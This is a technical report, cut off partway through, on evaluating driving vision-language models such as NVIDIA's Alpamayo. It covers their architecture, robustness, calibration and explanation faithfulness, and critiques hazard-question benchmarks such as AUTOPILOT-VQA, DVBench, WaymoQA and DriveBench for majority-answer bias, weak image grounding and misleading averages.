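# Interpretability and Robustness Requirements for Driving Vision-Language Models

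## What driving vision-language models do and what deployment asks of them

A driving vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes text and camera images of a road and produces text that describes the scene, answers a question about it, or recommends a manoeuvre and gives the reason. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that also outputs an action. In driving, this action is a trajectory, the car's planned positions over the next few seconds. Companies and university groups build these models to label driving video, advise other driving software and, in some designs, drive the car.

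Older self-driving systems use separate programs to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, with hand-written rules connecting them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, trace the move away from that design. Detection errors carry over into prediction and planning, growing along the way, and the rules work poorly in situations nobody foresaw. Networks that map images directly to a path removed the connections between programs, but left engineers with nothing to inspect when the car behaved oddly. Adding a language model was meant to give the system general knowledge, which should help in rare situations, and let it explain the car's actions in words.

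Both promises can be tested with questions. An evaluator shows the model a clip, asks what the danger is, and grades the answer. Hazard questions are about what in a scene could cause harm and what the driver should do, while incident questions are about a crash or near miss shown in a video. It is harder than it looks to determine how much a good score on such questions shows about a model's readiness for the road, partly because of how these models work internally.

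The following scene is the example used throughout this report. A car is travelling at about 38 km/h along a residential street. A van is parked on the right, and 20 metres ahead a pedestrian, half hidden behind the van, is about to step into the lane, so a careful driver would brake. The sun is low, and glare washes out the part of the front camera's image where the pedestrian meets the edge of the van.

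### From camera frames to an answer

The current example of a driving VLA is Alpamayo 2 Super, which the chip maker NVIDIA released for public download in August 2026. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, it combines a 32-billion-parameter "reasoner", which is a VLM, with a 2-billion-parameter "Action Expert", which turns the reasoner's internal state into a trajectory. (A parameter is one adjustable number in the network.) The model takes video from up to seven cameras, text, and a record of the car's recent motion. The model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), specifies four frames per camera.

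No technical paper covers this version, so the steps below follow the first and smaller model, now named Alpamayo 1, whose numbers are public. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's only full paper on the family, describes that model. NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026) states that all three generations share the same modular design.

First, the image encoder cuts each frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then halves the grid of patches in each direction, so that one token (the unit a language model processes) represents 28 by 28 pixels. A frame of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 16 × 10 = 160 tokens, and four cameras with four frames each produce 2,560 tokens.

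That compression matters for the pedestrian behind the van. The wide front camera covers 120 degrees. If the pixels of a 448-pixel frame are spread evenly over that angle, 25 centimetres of visible body at 20 metres would be about three pixels wide and fewer than twenty high, which fits inside a single token's square. The front telephoto camera covers only 30 degrees, so the same part of the body would be roughly eleven pixels by seventy. These are rough figures for one image size that the paper gives as an illustration, and the design also supports other ways of encoding images. Still, the hazard may occupy very little of the input, even without the glare.

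The language model then receives a single sequence that combines the image tokens with tokens for the text prompt and the car's past motion. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases, based on NVIDIA's released code. The model first processes all the input tokens in parallel through its 36 layers. Then it generates text one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. It stores intermediate results for every token in a memory called the key-value cache.

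The model's answer is a likely continuation of the images and the words together. If the images contribute little, the model can produce the answer from the words alone. For example, driving texts often pair a parked van on a residential street with a warning about pedestrians, so the model can give that warning whether or not anyone is standing behind the van.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions about driving scenes, reproduces its prompt for Alpamayo 1.5, the middle model of the family. The prompt describes the input as images from four cameras at four moments half a second apart, along with the car's recent path. The model must answer yes or no, or pick a letter from A to D, and then justify the choice in a few sentences. The prompt also instructs it to rely strictly on what the images and the vehicle's motion show. This instruction is sensible, but nothing in the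 architecture enforces it.

### How a VLA adds a trajectory

Hu and colleagues write the general form of a VLA as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is the VLM, and H is an action head that converts the VLM's internal representation into an action a. Some heads write out the path as words or special tokens, some compute the coordinates directly, and some score a set of candidate paths and pick one. Alpamayo's head starts from noise and refines it into a path.

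According to Jeon and colleagues, the Action Expert begins with a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures. It computes a correction and adds a tenth of it, doing this ten times. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts the result into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart, over the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA chose accelerations and curvatures because training directly on positions made the model sensitive to sensor noise.

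The model writes a reason, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, before it produces the trajectory. Each training example links one driving decision from a fixed list to causes visible before the decision. The decision that fits the street with the van is "yield", which covers slowing or stopping to give way to pedestrians, among others. In NVIDIA's introduction to the first model, the sample output for a construction zone is a sentence about moving left to gain clearance from cones in the lane, with a matching path.

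The car's trajectory can depend on the model's written reason, or mostly on other inputs. Jeon and colleagues point out that no separate interface links the reasoning to the Action Expert, which produces the trajectory. The Action Expert reads the key-value cache, which holds the results for the images, the prompt, the past motion and the written reason.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, give some evidence that written reasoning and trajectories depend on partly different parts of the model. On 100 driving clips, they estimated how much removing each small unit of Alpamayo 1.5's VLM would hurt each output. The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 of 36 and then diverged. When they chose which units to remove based only on importance to the text, the trajectory got worse; when they considered only importance to the trajectory, the text broke down.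 The explanation and the trajectory can therefore fail separately, although this does not make the stated reasons false.

### Labelling, advising and driving

How much a wrong answer matters depends on the model's job. Offline labelling carries the least immediate risk. A VLM in a data centre can search fleet recordings for rare scenes and write the causal labels used to train the next model. NVIDIA claims in its release post that this cuts annotation time from months to days. If the VLM labels the clip with the van "no hazard", nobody is hurt that day, but the error enters the training data.

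Driving vision-language models can also serve as teachers. NVIDIA's fact sheet describes the published Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers for smaller "student" models, which will run in the vehicle and learn to reproduce the teacher's outputs or internal features, a process called distillation. Smaller models are needed because memory in the vehicle is limited. Alpamayo 2 Super peaked at 72,115 MiB of memory, about 76 GB, in NVIDIA's seven-camera measurement, while the in-vehicle computer that NVIDIA names as the target has 64 GB. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with distilled models around late 2026 or early 2027. The student needs its own tests because the teacher's scores describe a model that will not be in the car.

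A VLM can also advise a separate planner. Hu and colleagues call this a dual system, in which a slow VLM supplies guidance and a faster planner decides the path and enforces physical and safety limits. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, comes close to this arrangement. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a "Driving VLM" that handles complex scenes. Waymo (2026) reserves instantaneous control for the fast part of the system. Alpamayo 2 Super can play a similar role by giving a conventional planner "meta-actions", which are short statements of intent such as yield or stop. In the example street, lidar might detect the pedestrian that the glare hides from the camera. Even correct advice from the VLM could reach the planner too late.

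The remaining job is driving, in which the VLA's own trajectory goes to the vehicle's controls. The Alpamayo-R1 paper reports urban road tests with a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output, during which the car in the example travels about a metre. Companies disagree about whether a model should do this job alone. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, while Waymo says it tried the same tools and found that purely end-to-end systems don't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has more experience with driverless operation than a research group does, but it is also commenting on its competitors' approach.

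### Robustness, grounding, calibration and faithful explanation

Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs get worse or stop resembling its training data. A corruption is a controlled degradation of the image, such as added fog, glare or blur. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A model can give the same answer under corruption without being robust. For example, a model that replies "slow down for pedestrians" on every street will give that reply through any amount of glare.

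Visual grounding here means that an answer depends on the relevant part of the image. If the answer is about a pedestrian, editing the pedestrian out of the image should change it, but editing out a tree on the other side of the road should not. NVIDIA uses "2D grounding" differently, to mean the boxes that Alpamayo 2 Super can draw around the objects it mentions. These boxes are useful for checking, but they are also model outputs, and a well-placed box does not prove that the answer came from the pixels inside it.

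A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it puts 80% confidence on its answer in each of 100 scenes, it should be right in about 80 of them. But the average can hide poor calibration in the cases that matter. Suppose 90 of the scenes are clear and the model is right in 74 of those, while the other ten have heavy glare and it is right in three. Its overall accuracy is 77%, close to the stated 80%, but its accuracy in glare is only 30%.

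An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a plausible chain of reasoning can be unsafe if it puts a pedestrian in the wrong place, and that text can look like reasoning when a separate planner or action head produced the action. If the car on the example street slows down and the model writes that it is yielding to a pedestrian behind the van, that explanation may be true, or the model may have slowed the car because the motion history showed that it was already braking. The explanation and the path would be identical in both cases, and the difference would appear only on another street, where the pedestrian is there but the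 car has not begun to brake. A counterfactual test looks for this difference directly by changing one input or one step of the reasoning and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a model's outputs with a recording. For trajectories the usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of the predicted and the recorded path:

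ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

Here d₁ is the distance between the two paths at the first time step, d₂ is the distance at the second, and so on. In the example, suppose the recorded human driver braked and stopped just short of the pedestrian, who crosses the lane 20 metres from where the car starts. The table gives positions along the street for that driver and for two invented plans.

| Time | Recorded driver | Plan A | Plan B |
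|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m | 9 m | 9 m |
| 2 s | 15 m | 16 m | 14 m |
| 3 s | 18 m | 21 m | 15 m |

Plans A and B both differ from the recording by 0, 1 and 3 metres, so each has an ADE of 4/3, or 1.33 metres. But plan A takes the car through the place where the pedestrian is crossing, while plan B leaves it five metres short. ADE measures how closely a plan matches what one driver did, regardless of which side of the pedestrian an error falls on.

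NVIDIA's headline figure for Alpamayo 2 Super is minADE_6, a variant of average displacement error in which the model generates six trajectories and only the one closest to the recording is scored. This is a reasonable way to credit a model for considering several futures, but a car on the road has to choose one trajectory without a recording to compare them against.

A closed-loop test lets the model's actions change what happens next. NVIDIA's developer guide contrasts this with replay, using a lane change as the example. In a replay, the vehicle in the next lane may keep to its recorded path whatever the tested car does, whereas a closed-loop simulator carries out the move, renders the new view, queries the model again, and can make the other vehicle respond. If the model brakes slightly late, the next frame shows the van and the pedestrian closer, with less room to stop. NVIDIA's *Taking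 Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* makes the same point about training, where continuous driving exposes compounding errors that fixed datasets miss. The results are only as good as the simulator, including how realistic its glare and pedestrian behavior are.

### What a deployer would want to know

In its model card, NVIDIA tells developers to run further tests before deployment, on both the component and the whole system, using data from their own use case. Suppose the model is asked about the example street and correctly replies that a pedestrian may step out from behind the van and that the driver should slow down. A deployer would still want to learn four things from the further tests.

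Deploying a driving vision-language model raises three questions. The first is whether its reply about a hazard rests on the sliver of pedestrian visible in the image, or only on the van and common patterns in driving text. The second is whether its confidence falls as the glare thickens, and whether anything in the vehicle responds to that fall. The third is whether its stated reason is what actually produced the reply, so that an engineer who reads it can learn how the model might behave on the next street as well as this one.

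The car may not act on the model's answer, and the answer and the planned path can even be based on different inputs. In the example settings that NVIDIA has validated for Alpamayo 2 Super, the trajectory task uses the front telephoto camera, while the question-answering task replaces it with a rear-facing one. The answer about the pedestrian and the path around the pedestrian would then come from separate runs of the model on different sets of images, and the run that answers the question would lack the camera with the closest view of the person behind the van.

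## How incident and hazard questions are built and scored

Designers of hazard benchmarks choose which clips to show, what to ask, which answers to allow and how to combine the results. These choices vary considerably between benchmarks, and they determine whether a high score is evidence that a model can recognize a hazard such as a pedestrian behind a van.

### AUTOPILOT-VQA from clip to score

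AUTOPILOT-VQA, which appeared in July 2026, consists of questions about road incidents filmed by dashcams. Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOPILOT VQA*, describe the more than 600 clips and the public competition they ran through Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. About 27% of the clips show a collision, 11% a near miss, 17% a hazard that the driver avoided in advance and 27% an uneventful drive. The paper doesn't say what the remaining clips, about 18%, show.

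Human annotators labelled the clips using 28 sub-questions. Some are about the setting, such as the weather, the time of day, the road layout and whether the surface was wet. Others are about the incident: what kind it was, who was involved, how they behaved, who was at fault, what could have prevented it and where the impact fell. A model must pick each answer from a fixed list of integer-coded options, some of which stand for "unknown" or "not applicable".

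An entry for the example street would therefore be a row of integers standing for daytime, clear weather, no collision and so on. This makes grading easy and repeatable, but the competition provides no evidence about explanations because entries contain no reasons to grade.

The score is the mean of the accuracies on the individual questions:

Score = (Acc₁ + Acc₂ + … + Acc_Q) / Q

Here Q is the number of questions and Acc₁ is the share of test clips on which the model answers question 1 correctly. Every question has the same weight, so a mistake about the road surface lowers the score as much as a mistake about who was hit.

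The competition drew 59 teams and 686 submissions. The top three teams on the public leaderboard scored 0.658, 0.655 and 0.654. Several teams passed 0.60, while many entries clustered between 0.39 and 0.40.

### What the average hides

The published results don't include accuracy for each question, so very different models could have produced the winning score. The table shows three invented models and uses an invented split of the 28 sub-questions, with 16 about the context and 12 about the incident.

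| Invented model | Context questions (16) | Incident questions (12) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 33% | 0.656 |
| B | 66% | 66% | 0.660 |
| C | 47% | 90% | 0.654 |

Model A describes the road well but gets two out of three incident questions wrong. Model C often misjudges the weather or the lanes but usually identifies the incident correctly. A company sorting crash footage would want C, even though it would rank last of the three on the leaderboard.

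The real split is probably different. *Samsung R&D Institute Ukraine's Visual Intelligence Team at CVPR 2026*, Samsung Research's account of the fourth-place entry, lists 25 scored fields, while the benchmark paper has 28 sub-questions. At least 14 of the 25 seem to concern the incident. A model that scored 90% on the other 11 would need only about 47% on those 14 to match the winner's overall score.

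The fields also depend on one another. In Samsung's system, when the model answers that there was no collision, a fixed rule fills in nine other fields, including those for the impact. A single judgement can therefore determine ten of the 25 answers for a clip. If it is right, all ten are scored as correct, and if it is wrong, most or all of them may be wrong.

The scoring of "unknown" answers is a further problem, as Samsung's account shows. The team's main model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 0.638. When the team noticed that "unknown" answers were lowering the score, it replaced them with the combined guesses of several other models, and the score rose to 0.650. This was sensible in a competition, because a guess might be right, while "unknown" scores nothing unless the annotators also chose it. In a car, though, it would be useful for the model to report that glare hides the edge of the van, because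 the car could then slow down. Damodharan and colleagues write that models must learn to recognise when a clip doesn't contain enough information, but this result suggests that their scoring rule rewarded guessing in those cases.

### Claims that the results don't settle

The benchmark paper reports neither a human score nor how often two annotators agreed, so readers cannot check its conclusion that no entry came close to human reliability. The conclusion may well be true. But while people rarely disagree about whether it is raining, they may often disagree about fault or about which measure would have prevented a crash. If two careful annotators chose the same answer on only 80% of clips, a model could hardly be expected to do much better.

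The paper also states that errors are "likely concentrated" in questions about causes and relations, and concludes that current models are better at perception than reasoning. The claim about where the errors fall is a guess, although the organisers could have measured this because they hold the submissions and the answer key.

The mix of incidents is fairly balanced, but the mix of settings is not, which weakens the paper's claim that balance prevents a model from scoring well just by giving common answers. Road surfaces are dry in 83% of clips, and 70% of incidents happen in daytime. If the test clips resemble the whole collection, a program that always answers "dry" would get 83% on the road surface question. The paper doesn't report the score for giving the most common answer to every question, which would be a useful baseline, especially for comparison with the entries clustered at 0.39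 to 0.40.

The paper suggests that strong results probably require adapting a model to the task rather than only prompting it. Samsung's result of 0.638 counts somewhat against this, because the team describes elaborate prompting, a fixed order of questions and rules for repairing inconsistent answers, but no further training of Qwen3.5-27B.

### DVBench and the order of the options

Unlike AUTOPILOT-VQA, three other benchmarks publish a breakdown by question type. *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DVBench, which has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on 25 abilities. Its 4,000 five-second clips come from a large American study that recorded ordinary drivers between 2010 and 2013. Half of the clips show normal driving, 40% show a crash and 10% show a near-crash.

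DVBench has an unusually strict scoring rule. Many models favour a particular answer position, such as the first option, whatever the question. Zeng and colleagues therefore ask each question as many times as it has options, moving the correct answer to a different position each time, and give credit only if the model is right every time. On a four-option question, random guessing has a 1 in 256 (4⁴) chance of earning credit, or about 0.4%, compared with 25% if the question were asked once.

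None of the 14 models passed 40% under this rule. The best, LLaVA-One-Vision-72B, scored 35.7%, or 36.8% when the question included definitions of driving terms. It had scored 45.0% with one attempt per question, so it lost about a fifth of its score when the options were reordered. A score of 36% under this rule is much further above chance than 36% on an ordinary test. Still, a model is unreliable if its answer about the parked van changes when "pedestrian" moves from option B to option D.

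Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, helped moderately. Training on 2,880 DVBench questions raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 25.1% to 36.0%. Defining the terms in the prompt had already raised it more, from 10.6% to 25.1%, so part of the model's difficulty was apparently with technical phrases like "relation to junction". Definitions helped most other models much less, and the average gain was 1.8 points.

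DVBench also allows a rough check of whether models perceive well and reason badly, and the results are mixed. On perception, MiniCPM-V, another of the stronger models, scored 70.0% for weather, light and road surface but only 19.4% for road geometry and the number of lanes. On reasoning, it scored 53.4% for risk and hazard assessment and 27.3% for causes and responsibility. LLaVA-One-Vision-72B had almost the same overall score for perception (36.7%) and reasoning (36.4%). Questions about fault do look hard, as Damodharan and colleagues suspected, but some context questions are just as hard, so the errors behind a score of 0.658 may not mainly concern the incident.

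### WaymoQA and the gap between normal and dangerous scenes

In *WaymoQA*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2025) ask whether models do worse in dangerous scenes. Their dataset has about 35,000 question-answer pairs that human annotators wrote about recordings published by Waymo. The model receives views from eight cameras, which matters when the safe response to a hazard ahead depends on a car behind. Each test question has four options and uses either a single moment or a video.

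The dataset separates normal scenes from safety-critical ones. Annotators identified the safety-critical scenes using a list of pre-crash situations from the American road safety regulator. On single-moment questions, GPT-5.2 scored 75.7% in normal scenes and 64.5% in safety-critical ones. On video questions, the gap was wider, with scores of 79.1% and 61.6%. Human experts scored about 96% in both kinds of scene and both formats, so badly written questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

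The annotators adjusted the wrong options until models without special training scored roughly between 30% and 70%, so an absolute score of 60% partly reflects the difficulty they chose. They also tried to make the wrong options plausible enough that a model couldn't find the answer from the text alone, but checking whether a model uses the image requires a separate test.

In some of the dangerous-scene questions, the model must first choose how to deal with the immediate hazard and then identify the risk that choice creates. If the car swings around the parked van, for example, it may meet an oncoming vehicle. Counting an answer as correct only if both steps are right is closer to what a driver needs, since getting only one right is rarely safe. When Yu and colleagues applied this rule, GPT-5.2's score fell from 67.8% to 60.9%, and Gemma3-27B's from 63.1% to 49.5%.

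Fine-tuning on WaymoQA's training questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 61.1% to 71.2% on dangerous single-moment scenes, and from 49.5% to 65.0% on dangerous video. On video, the gap between normal and dangerous scenes shrank from 23 points to 11. The small model then scored higher overall than GPT-5.2, though by only 0.2 points on video. The training and test questions share the same 62 question types and the same source of recordings. The gain shows that a model can learn this kind of question, but some of it may come from familiarity with the annotators' phrasing. Testing the model on footage from another company's cameras, with questions written by another team, would help show how much.

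### DSBench and hazards inside the car

A distracted driver can turn a manageable hazard into a crash, so an assistance system may have to monitor the cabin as well as the road. *DSBench* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both, using 3,000 scenes selected from more than ten public datasets. Six of its ten categories are about the road, including traffic rules, weather and moving obstacles. The other four cover the driver's attention, emotion and actions, and the state of the cockpit. One kind of question pairs an instruction to continue straight ahead with an image showing a red light, and the correct response is to refuse.

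Models answer in free text, and another model, Kimi-VL, grades each answer from 0 to 100. The best commercial model, Seed-1.6, averaged 49.5, with 60.6 on moving obstacles, 38.2 on static ones and 27.6 on the cockpit. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their own data, which raised its average from 33.0 to 68.4 and its cockpit score from 22.8 to 80.1.

Those scores are hard to interpret in terms of safety. An average of 50 doesn't mean that half the answers were right, and a fluent answer that misses the one important pedestrian might still score fairly well. Yu and colleagues chose multiple choice for WaymoQA partly because research has found that model graders tend to prefer answers that are longer or written in their own style. Meng and colleagues' questions have a similar weakness, because GPT-4o helped write them and human experts reviewed a 10% sample. All the questions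 in a subcategory were accepted once reviewers had approved or corrected 80% of the sampled ones, so a fair number of flawed questions may have got through. The very large improvement on cockpit questions could come from a better understanding of cockpits or from learning what an expected answer looks like.

The table sets the three benchmarks side by side.

| Benchmark | Input | Scoring | Best result without training on the benchmark | Result after fine-tuning |
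|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVBench | 5-second road video | Right in every order of the options | 36.8% (LLaVA-One-Vision-72B) | 36.0% (Qwen2-VL-7B, from 25.1%) |
| WaymoQA, single moment | Eight camera views | One choice from four | 67.4% (GPT-5.2) | 72.9% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 62.4%) |
| WaymoQA, video | 50 frames from 14 seconds | One choice from four | 72.6% (GPT-5.2) | 72.8% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 63.8%) |
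| DSBench | Road and cabin images | 0 to 100 from a grading model | 49.5 (Seed-1.6) | 68.4 (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 33.0) |

Without extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 62.4 on WaymoQA's single-moment questions and 33.0 on DSBench. A score such as "65% on hazard questions" is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked and how they were scored.

None of the three papers tests a model released in 2026. The newest model in WaymoQA is GPT-5.2, the newest in DVBench are from the Qwen2-VL generation, and DSBench includes Seed-1.6 and Qwen3-VL-plus. General models have improved quickly since then, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. It is an open question whether the gap between normal and dangerous scenes has also closed.

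### Questions after the incident and questions before it

Most AUTOPILOT-VQA questions about an incident, such as where the impact fell, make sense only after it has happened. They suit insurance work, accident research and the labelling of fleet recordings, but a car needs answers before the incident.

On the example street, the car travels at about 10.6 metres per second and the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. Under firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 9 metres to stop. That leaves 11 metres, or about one second, to notice the hazard and begin to brake. A model that identifies the pedestrian after a second and a half would get full marks on a question about the whole clip, even though the car would hit the pedestrian.

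A test of anticipation has to withhold the frames that show the outcome, and should record how early the warning comes. The workshop that hosted AUTOPILOT-VQA ran a separate contest for anticipation. Seoul National University's *Sangmin Hong won the 1st place in the Zero-Shot Accident Anticipation Challenge* (2026) describes the winning method, which combines pretrained video models with descriptions of the scene and accumulates an estimate of risk over time, without training on labelled accidents. A good result in one contest is little indication of how a model would do in the other, since explaining a crash and predicting one require different evidence.

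WaymoQA lies somewhere in between. Some of its questions present a single moment and ask how a road user will move or where in the scene a danger could be hidden. The hidden-danger questions resemble the parked van case, and GPT-5.2 got 53.0% of them right, compared with 94.9% for human experts. On questions about when in a video the situation became dangerous, GPT-5.2 scored 49.0% and the experts 94.0%. These questions don't test early warning because the model has the whole video, but a model that can't find the moment of danger afterwards is unlikely to find it in time.

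Even the questions that require prediction reveal part of the answer. "What is a safety-critical object?" implies that there is one. On the road, nobody prompts the system at the right moment, and for most of the drive the correct answer is that nothing is wrong.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

A model can miss a real hazard or report one on an ordinary street. Accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, so when hazards are rare, it can seem acceptable even if the model misses all of them. If 27% of clips show a collision, a model that always answers "no collision" is right 73% of the time.

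*VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in practice. The NVIDIA team trained VLMs to find crashes in dashcam recordings and tested them on 198 short clips, divided equally between collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. Before fine-tuning, Cosmos-Reason1, from the model family on which Alpamayo-R1 builds, recognised 98% of the normal clips but none of the collisions, because it labelled almost everything normal. After fine-tuning on the raw mix of recordings, in which collisions are rare, a version of the model reached 56.6% accuracy, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, but still found no collisions.

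Two measures separate the errors. Recall is the share of real events that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real:

Recall = events found / all events

Precision = events found / all alarms

Fine-tuning on a more balanced mix, with captions and other questions added, brought accuracy to 77.3%. For collisions, precision was 0.947 and recall 0.545, which means the model found 36 collisions, missed 30 and wrongly labelled two other clips as collisions. It called at least 20 of the 30 missed collisions near-collisions, a less serious error than calling them normal driving. The published figures imply that the model missed 19 of 132 events and raised false alarms on four of 66 normal clips when judged as a warning system that only has to distinguish an event from normal driving.

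The model raised four false alarms on the 66 clips without an event. At that rate, it would raise about 44 in an uneventful hour of driving, which contains 720 five-second clips. Sixty-six clips are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and a real system could require several alarms in a row before acting. Still, precision from a balanced test can't be applied to real driving. Two-thirds of the test clips contained an event, so nearly all the alarms were real. If one clip in 10,000 contained an event, the same model would raise roughly 700 false alarms for every real one.

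Models miss some incidents because the sampled video frames don't show them. Bhat and colleagues note that a collision may be visible for less than half a second. When they gave the model one frame per second, it detected almost no near-collisions and its overall accuracy was 40.9%, compared with 76.3% at 30 frames per second. The WaymoQA video tests use 50 frames from 14 seconds, or fewer than four per second, so missing frames may explain some of the errors there.

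When a VLM searches recordings for crashes, a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few seconds to dismiss, so it makes sense to accept many of them to avoid missing a rare event. In a car that drives itself, missing a pedestrian can be fatal, but braking hard for nothing can cause a rear-end collision, and a driver who gets warnings on every street will soon ignore them. A single average score cannot serve both uses. AUTOPILOT-VQA could already report false alarms and misses separately, because its collection includes uneventful drives as well as collisions, and each entry states whether a collision took place.

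## Whether answers depend on the image

A hazard score counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. The simplest test of whether the images contributed is to remove them, ask the same questions and measure how far the score falls. If a model still warns about pedestrians when the camera image is black, the same warning on a real image of a person behind a van is weak evidence that the model detected that person.

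### DriveBench with and without images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, ran this test on 12 models, most of them from 2024. Their benchmark, DriveBench, is built from 200 moments in DriveLM, a public set of questions about recordings from a car with six cameras. It has 1,261 questions covering four driving tasks: 400 perception questions about the objects around the car and how they are moving, 61 prediction questions about what those objects will do, 600 planning questions about which actions the car could take, and 200 behaviour questions about the car's own steering and speed.

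Each model answered questions in 17 settings. One used clean images, 15 used corrupted images (with problems such as fog, darkness, motion blur, lost frames and compression errors), and the "text-only" setting used only black images. The benchmark has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs, including added questions about the corruptions. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo graded the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores of six models, with the corrupted-image score averaged over all 15 corruptions.

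| Model (clean / corrupted / text-only) | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4 / 35.3 / 36.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 49.1 | 75.8 / 75.4 / 73.2 | 45.4 / 44.3 / 50.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 / 32.7 / 33.6 | 45.5 / 37.9 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 55.3 / 34.6 | 54.6 / 40.8 / 20.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 23.4 / 23.4 / 22.4 | 37.0 / 37.8 / 24.0 | 34.3 / 35.0 / 38.9 | 33.0 / 32.4 / 32.8 |
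| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24.2 / 19.6 / 13.9 | 35.1 / 35.9 / 28.4 | 45.3 / 44.4 / 27.6 | 48.2 / 39.4 / 11.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 30.1 / 26.9 / 17.7 | 49.4 / 43.5 / 5.6 | 61.3 / 63.1 / 53.4 | 51.3 / 49.8 / 39.5 |
| DriveLM (trained on driving data) | 16.9 / 16.0 / 8.8 | 44.3 / 39.7 / 4.7 | 68.7 / 67.6 / 65.2 | 42.8 / 40.4 / 27.8 |

For four of the six models left out here, the behaviour scores in the paper's main table differ from those in its appendix.

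Corruption made little difference to most of these scores. GPT-4o did about as well with black images as with clean ones, and across 12 models and four tasks, 18 of the 48 scores in the main table were higher without images. Xie and colleagues describe the text-only scores as closely aligned with the clean ones. That is true of GPT-4o but not of Qwen2-VL-72B or DriveLM, whose prediction scores fell sharply. The planning questions, such as which actions are safe, are the closest to hazard questions. Without images, GPT-4o kept 97% of its planning score and DriveLM kept 95%.

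Accuracy is simpler to measure on the multiple-choice questions. On perception questions with three options, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with images and 59.5% without, and Phi-3.5 scored 56.5% with images and 58.5% without, while LLaVA-NeXT fell from 55.0% to 34.5% without them. On behaviour questions with four options, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. Random guessing gives 25%, so the images had no effect there because the model couldn't do the task even with them.

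People did need the images. In a small check on 15 of the 200 moments, human accuracy on the perception questions fell from 93.3% with clean images to an average of about 61% over the 15 corruptions. GPT-4o averaged 57% over the same corruptions, barely below its clean score. The human score on clean images also answers the objection that a single frame may not show how a car is moving, since the frame showed enough for people to answer nearly all of the sampled questions.

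### The majority answer

In the DriveLM data, "going ahead" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of behaviour questions, so a program that always gives this answer would score that much without seeing the images. That score is the majority-answer baseline, the share of questions whose correct answer is the most common one. The table uses three invented models and assumes that left and right turns split the remaining 21.4% equally.

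| Invented model | Original mix of answers | Equal numbers of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: always "going ahead" | 78.6% | 33.3% |
| B: right on 75% of each answer | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| C: right on 95% of "going ahead" and 30% of turns | 81.1% | 51.7% |

On the original mix of answers, model C scores highest and model B lowest, although B is the only model that reliably recognises turns. C's 81.1% closes only about 12% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. When each answer is equally common, B scores highest and model A lowest. Cars on the road mostly go straight, so the rebalanced score does not predict accuracy there, and an evaluator needs both scores.

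Xie and colleagues chose their 200 moments to balance the answers, but the perception questions remained unbalanced. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" to all of them and scored exactly 50.0% in every setting, so that was the correct answer to half of them. GPT-4o's 59.0% is 26 points above random guessing among three options, but only nine points above giving that same answer every time.

Given black images, GPT-4o also scored higher than the constant reply, so the questions must have contained other clues. The questions identify each object by its camera and its position in the image. An object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a car in the same lane, and probably going ahead. Xie and colleagues plotted Qwen2-VL-7B's text-only answers and found that they varied with the camera and position in the question. Balancing the answers doesn't remove these clues.

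Other driving datasets share DriveLM's problem. Xie and colleagues found that "stop" and "going ahead" dominate BDD-X, an older dataset. In AUTOPILOT-VQA, the roads are dry in 83% of clips, so a model can often answer questions about the road surface correctly without using the image.

### Scores that reward fluent guesses

Free-text answers have no majority option to pick, but the scoring has its own weaknesses. ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap measure, finds the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. In its usual form:

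ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

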